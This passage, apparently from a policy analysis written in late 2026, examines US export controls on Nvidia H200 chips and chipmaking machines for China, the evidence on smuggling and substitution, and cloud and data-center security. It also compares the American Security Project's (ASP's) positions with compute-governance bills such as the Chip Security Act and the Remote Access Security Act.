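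*Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, was already complaining in January that China was "rejecting" the H200. According to Feith, none had arrived by April. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). American licensing does not seem to have been the main obstacle by then. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported the next day that the number of licensed buyers was growing. Kessler had also pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

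China approved its first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, case by case. The United States had reportedly licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that shipments had stopped and that the company's forecast included no more. Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with Trump, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The day before Kress spoke, BIS had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips abroad (Tang, *Trump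 administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

Even at a low guess of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s, so there was no flood of chips, and Manning deserves credit for saying so. But Beijing's refusal also removed most of the benefits. Chips that Chinese companies cannot install at home don't displace Huawei's there or add to American influence, and the US government's 25% share of $2.4 billion is only $600 million.

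The refusal also does not show that the chips were of little use to China. McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier ban on the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain something better. Feith suggested that some officials wanted to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling. Beijing can reverse its import limits at any time, which makes them an unreliable safeguard for American security policy.

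### Limiting China's total compute

Manning's test covers only what China's army and intelligence services could do with H200s. Many supporters of controls care most about limiting the total computing power available to China, and with it the models that Chinese companies can train and run. On this view, a chip can be worth withholding even if it gives the army no new ability.

Feith made that case in June 2026. He argued that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, so its main constraint is a shortage of chips. He estimated American production for 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

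Those figures come from IFP, which had also estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2, depending mostly on how many H200s China bought and how much American companies could use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Manning stressed that the H200 would soon be two generations old. But a buyer can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and IFP calculated that Chinese labs could match American training clusters with H200s at about 50% higher cost. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the same generation as the H200.

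*The Lithography Loophole*, which Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres wrote for the American Enterprise Institute in April 2026, applies similar reasoning to the machines that make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The best ones, from ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet machines and have to expose the most intricate layers two to four times. As a result, SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips may work.

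Even so, Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone. Fedasiuk and Torres think China's existing machines can print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026. They propose denying such machines to the whole country and stopping ASML from servicing the ones already there.

Their account poses a problem for Manning because the controls that failed were narrow. Officials restricted named companies and declared uses, so unlisted companies could buy the machines legally and adapt them. Fedasiuk and Torres would instead restrict machines by what they can do. Such a limit is precise, although it covers every Chinese buyer, and they argue that it would save BIS work because officials would not have to prove what a buyer intended. They call logic dies the most consequential bottleneck, but they probably overrate them. By their own figures, China can already print as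 many as Huawei needs, so controls on memory should matter more for the next few years.

### Leaks, costs and substitutes

Manning's general reply is that broad controls leak and are expensive to police. The evidence of leaks is good, and much of it comes from supporters of controls. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted servers to China through Malaysia.

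The US government caused some of the leakage. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad could apparently buy Blackwells, and BIS did not clarify that they needed a license until May 31, 2026. This was careless rule-making, and a narrower policy could have had the same loophole. The smuggled total is also small by American standards, at less than 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Manning mentioned "millions" spent on oversight and enforcement, which is little for a policy that affects billions of dollars in sales.

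The more serious objection is that controls speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI adds that the scarcity of American chips pushes Chinese labs to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the labs' complaints help Huawei improve those chips. So far these efforts have had limited success. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

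Like Girishankar and Borman, Feith argued that controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency, and pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls. Manning's prediction about Beijing supports Feith's argument, because if China will protect Huawei whatever Washington offers to sell, offering H200s can't do much to slow its shift to domestic chips.

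The export controls have almost certainly slowed China's production of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. In June 2026, Sacks thought China trailed by six to nine months, a small gap for a country whose main chip designer produces about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's computing power. Smuggled and rented chips must explain some of that, along with good engineering and the training of Chinese models on American models' answers. Nobody knows how good China's models would be if its companies had been free to buy what they wanted, but in September 2025 Patel and colleagues guessed that without the controls DeepSeek would already have released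 both R2 and V4.

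## What does ASP want done about cloud computing and data centers, and how does that compare with compute governance?

Cloud companies keep chips in data centers and rent out time on them over the internet, so a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips at home may still be able to train a model on them in Indonesia. ASP has published two reports on this infrastructure. *Huawei and Hyperscalers* (2025), with Manning as lead author, is about the rivalry between American and Chinese cloud companies ("hyperscalers" are the largest of them). *Securing the Stack*, published eleven months later, is about protecting American data centers from attack. In both, ASP calls for more government intervention than Manning does when writing about chip sales.

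### The contest for the cloud

ASP says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control 63% of a $900 billion global cloud market. The percentage is sound, since Duffy's *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem* also gives the three companies nearly two-thirds. But Duffy's figure is for cloud infrastructure services, such as rented servers and storage. The $900 billion probably includes much more, such as subscription software, where the three companies' share could be quite different.

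ASP's main complaint is that some American companies are "trading data and compute for Chinese market access". The Washington Examiner's *Cloud partnerships with Chinese state industry poses grave danger to American data* summarizes the argument, which builds on *Code War*. ASP says that because Amazon and Microsoft work through Chinese partners in mainland China, they must store all Chinese data there and hand over foreign data, including Americans', on request. The Examiner notes that a legal right to request data does not prove that either company has handed any over. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that China does not always enforce the law and that Microsoft would refuse to comply, but the Republican questioning him doubted this.

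Another concern relates more directly to the dispute over chips. In April 2024 China began letting users in certain special economic zones access American hardware and software that they could not otherwise get in China. ASP argued that American companies serving those zones would have to accept strict rules on censorship, surveillance and data transfer. A few months later, Reuters reported that eleven Chinese entities had sought or gained access to such technology through Amazon and Microsoft.

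One of these dangers already existed in the United States. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* that Trump signed a law against the practice that December. The ban has a clear target and an obvious security purpose, so it is a good example of the "targeted and precise" rule Manning prefers.

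ASP blames Chinese state support for much of Huawei's growth in the cloud. CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* also attributes the growth to American sanctions, which had limited Huawei's supply of chips for mobile phones and made cloud computing essential to the company's survival. Huawei's cloud revenue grew 168% in 2020, although the pandemic also helped. Manning could have used this as evidence that controls backfire.

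ASP's *Global Government Cloud Partnerships Map* accompanies the report. ASP says that American companies, Chinese state-funded groups and international organizations work with more than 160 foreign governments on cloud infrastructure and other parts of AI. The map's introduction does not explain how ASP found the agreements or chose which to include. The agreements range from billion-dollar investments in national internet companies to subsidized loans and training programs, so the total can't show which country is ahead. CSIS used a narrower definition, searching open sources for deals in which Huawei supplied cloud infrastructure or e-government services to governments or state-owned companies. It found 70 such deals in 41 countries up to April 2021. Another researcher could repeat that count, though it is now old.

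ASP thinks these contracts matter because they give the supplier's government access to information. In *Interactive Map — Global Government Cloud Partnerships*, it acknowledges that both Washington and Beijing can require their companies to hand over sensitive national security data from their global networks. It argues that the United States does so only under stringent and transparent conditions, whereas Beijing often transfers data in bulk without notice. Foreign governments may find this distinction less reassuring than ASP does, especially since the Examiner reports that ASP counts collecting data for security purposes among the benefits of American dominance. Duffy argues that the Trump administration's foreign policy is speeding up other countries' efforts to depend less on American cloud companies. Better terms of trade won't solve this problem for Manning's plan to spread American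 technology abroad.

ASP recommended a law to stop American technology companies from transferring data or restricted technologies to adversaries. It also wanted the government to treat protecting cloud infrastructure as a national security priority and to divide its cloud contracts among more companies. The last recommendation follows from Manning's warning about vendor lock-in.

### Keeping data centers running

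ASP took up the last of these recommendations in *Cloud of War* in October 2025. According to *ASP AI Imperative 2030 'Cloud of War' Highlights Need for Defensive AI* (2025), ASP examined 678,000 software packages written in Python and counted 21.4 million downloads of automated break-in tools over six months. Security testers use the same tools to find weaknesses in their own systems, so downloads are a poor measure of attacks. ASP wanted Congress to increase funding for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats.

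*Securing the Stack*, which Manning and four students wrote with a research team at Columbia University, is broader. Its central idea is "continuity of compute", or keeping AI data centers working through attacks and accidents. American agencies have documented more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which a system's output is the main basis for a significant decision. If the data center running such a system fails, work that depends on the system may stop.

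The fullest protection is to duplicate everything, including the power supply, cooling and AI hardware, and keep the copy hundreds of miles away. But this would leave expensive chips idle when, according to ASP, demand for compute already exceeds supply. About 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and electricity was the main constraint. ASP recommends building more data centers and power plants and speeding up permits. Deciding first which systems need a complete backup would probably be cheaper.

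ASP estimates that by 2030 the country needs at least $500 billion more than current projections for compute, and $2 billion more for cyber and physical defenses. *Securing the Stack* shows no calculation for either number, so both are best read as rough guesses. The endnote for the first cites an article by the consulting firm Bain about meeting demand for computing power, but total demand for AI is different from the spare capacity needed in an emergency. The endnote for the second cites a property broker's guide to data center construction costs, which can't show how much security is missing.

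ASP is more specific about Chinese components. American companies buy circuit boards from Victory Giant, cooling equipment from Lingyi iTech and Feilong, and optical transceivers from Innolight. (Transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back, so that data can travel through fiber-optic cables.) ASP worries about relying on a rival for these parts and about surveillance or sabotage devices hidden in them, but it cites no case of such a device. It doesn't propose a ban, but in September 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026).

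Data centers abroad also face physical attack. According to ASP, Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones on March 1, 2026, in the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to investigate whether the facilities hosted American military and intelligence work. ASP fears that such attacks will drive countries toward Chinese suppliers, and points out that no law defines the US government's obligations to privately owned data centers overseas. The number of targets will grow as the United States spreads its technology. ASP names "OpenAI for Countries" as one exposed program, and OpenAI is an ASP donor.

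ASP mainly recommends making AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists sixteen sectors and assigns each an agency to coordinate its security. AI data centers aren't a sector, so no agency leads the response when someone attacks one. ASP wants President Trump to add the largest facilities to the list and put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. Under ASP's plan, CISA would set minimum security standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and operators would report serious incidents. A permanent body would coordinate data centers with the water, power and communications systems they rely on.

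The argument for coordination is good, because even a well-guarded data center will fail without electricity or water. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that distributes electricity and treats drinking water. But ASP also blames overlapping regulations for slowing construction and concentrating the market, and new standards could make both problems worse unless they replace some of the old ones.

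Manning thinks the American government is badly suited to policing chip exports but wants it to supervise data centers. These positions are compatible because inspecting a limited number of large buildings at home is much easier than tracking millions of chips through resellers abroad.

### The three functions of compute governance

Compute governance also relies on AI needing physical chips in large buildings. ASP mostly wants to protect those buildings, whereas supporters of compute governance want to use them to influence who can develop AI and how. They usually describe three functions: seeing who has compute, directing who gets it, and enforcing limits on its use.

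The Chip Security Act is mainly meant to make advanced chips easier to track, since the manufacturer and the government can easily lose track of a chip once it has left its first buyer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The options include inspections, company statements and electronic location checks.

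A location check can work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that another device can't easily fake. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply 10 milliseconds after sending the message, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

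The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

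Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, sensibly objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. A bigger weakness may be that the Commerce Department can choose among the mechanisms, so the law would not guarantee location checks.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Congress was considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, a plan Beijing had denounced in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills that would further restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The same day, Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia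 chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the US government would have controlled who got compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that each country in the middle tier could have imported chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the cap would have allowed roughly 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 16,000). A country could have doubled its cap by adopting American-style chip controls, and American cloud companies vetted by the government could have built data centers there outside the cap, subject to separate limits. The rule would therefore have rewarded countries for using American clouds, which ASP also wants to encourage. Since the Trump administration rescinded the rule,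 Washington has used narrower controls, such as the volume limit on H200 exports to China.

### The dispute over renting chips

For enforcement, the most important unfinished bill is the Remote Access Security Act. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that American export law was written for goods and technology that cross borders, and that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. A company that cannot legally buy a chip could therefore rent one. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance also trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

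The bill would let BIS apply existing export controls to remote use that could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Cloud companies would then have to identify their customers and turn some away. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

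There is a reasonable case for letting Chinese companies use American cloud services. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this lets the US government see what they are doing, keeps customers for American cloud companies and preserves leverage for later. A provider can also cut off a customer, while a chip is hard to recall once sold. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so the cutoff may come too late.

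The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026)). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as moving through Congress, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December. BIS restricted remote use abroad in November, but the bill would still matter for data centers inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that BIS has few tools there, because a sale to a company operating in the country is not an export.

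A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Two House members introduced it in June 2026.

ASP's views match this program only in part:

| Function | Example | Status in early December 2026 | ASP's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing who has compute | Location checks in the Chip Security Act | Under negotiation | Not known |
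| Directing who gets it | Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded in 2025 | Manning opposes broad controls but accepts some limits on buyers; view of the caps not known |
| Enforcing limits | Remote access controls in the Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law | Supports a ban on transferring restricted technology; view of the act not known |

*Securing the Stack* covers neither location checks nor remote access. Under its reporting rules, the government would learn who had attacked a data center, but not who was renting chips there. The Examiner's article on *Huawei and Hyperscalers* mentions the Remote Access Security Act as background, not as a bill ASP endorsed. In the same article, Manning complained that China was "finding holes in our export controls", but that doesn't amount to supporting a particular bill. ASP's proposed ban on transferring restricted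 technology could cover rented chips, depending on what counts as a transfer.

### Can Manning oppose trading compute and support selling chips?

Selling H200s to China looks very much like trading compute for access to the Chinese market. Manning led the report that condemned such trades in July 2025, then defended the H200 decision in December 2025.

The two positions are consistent if Manning objects to what China gains beyond ordinary computing power. A cloud partnership can expose American data to Chinese security agencies and lasts for years under rules that Beijing can change, whereas a chip sale involves a finished product and no American data. Access to that data would probably give China's army or intelligence services a new ability, which Manning thought the H200 would not.

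This reading can also explain the word "compute" in ASP's complaint. INF Tech, for example, rented Blackwell chips, which Washington had refused to let Nvidia sell to China. Someone could reasonably oppose renting out chips above the legal limit while supporting the sale of chips below it. But this reading is an interpretation, because ASP's summary does not specify which compute ASP means.

ASP's report treats the spread of Chinese cloud services abroad as a threat, and better chips would make those services more competitive. Most of the H200s that Beijing approved in August 2026 had to stay outside mainland China, so the sales that Manning defended could help Chinese companies compete for the foreign customers that ASP wants American companies to win.
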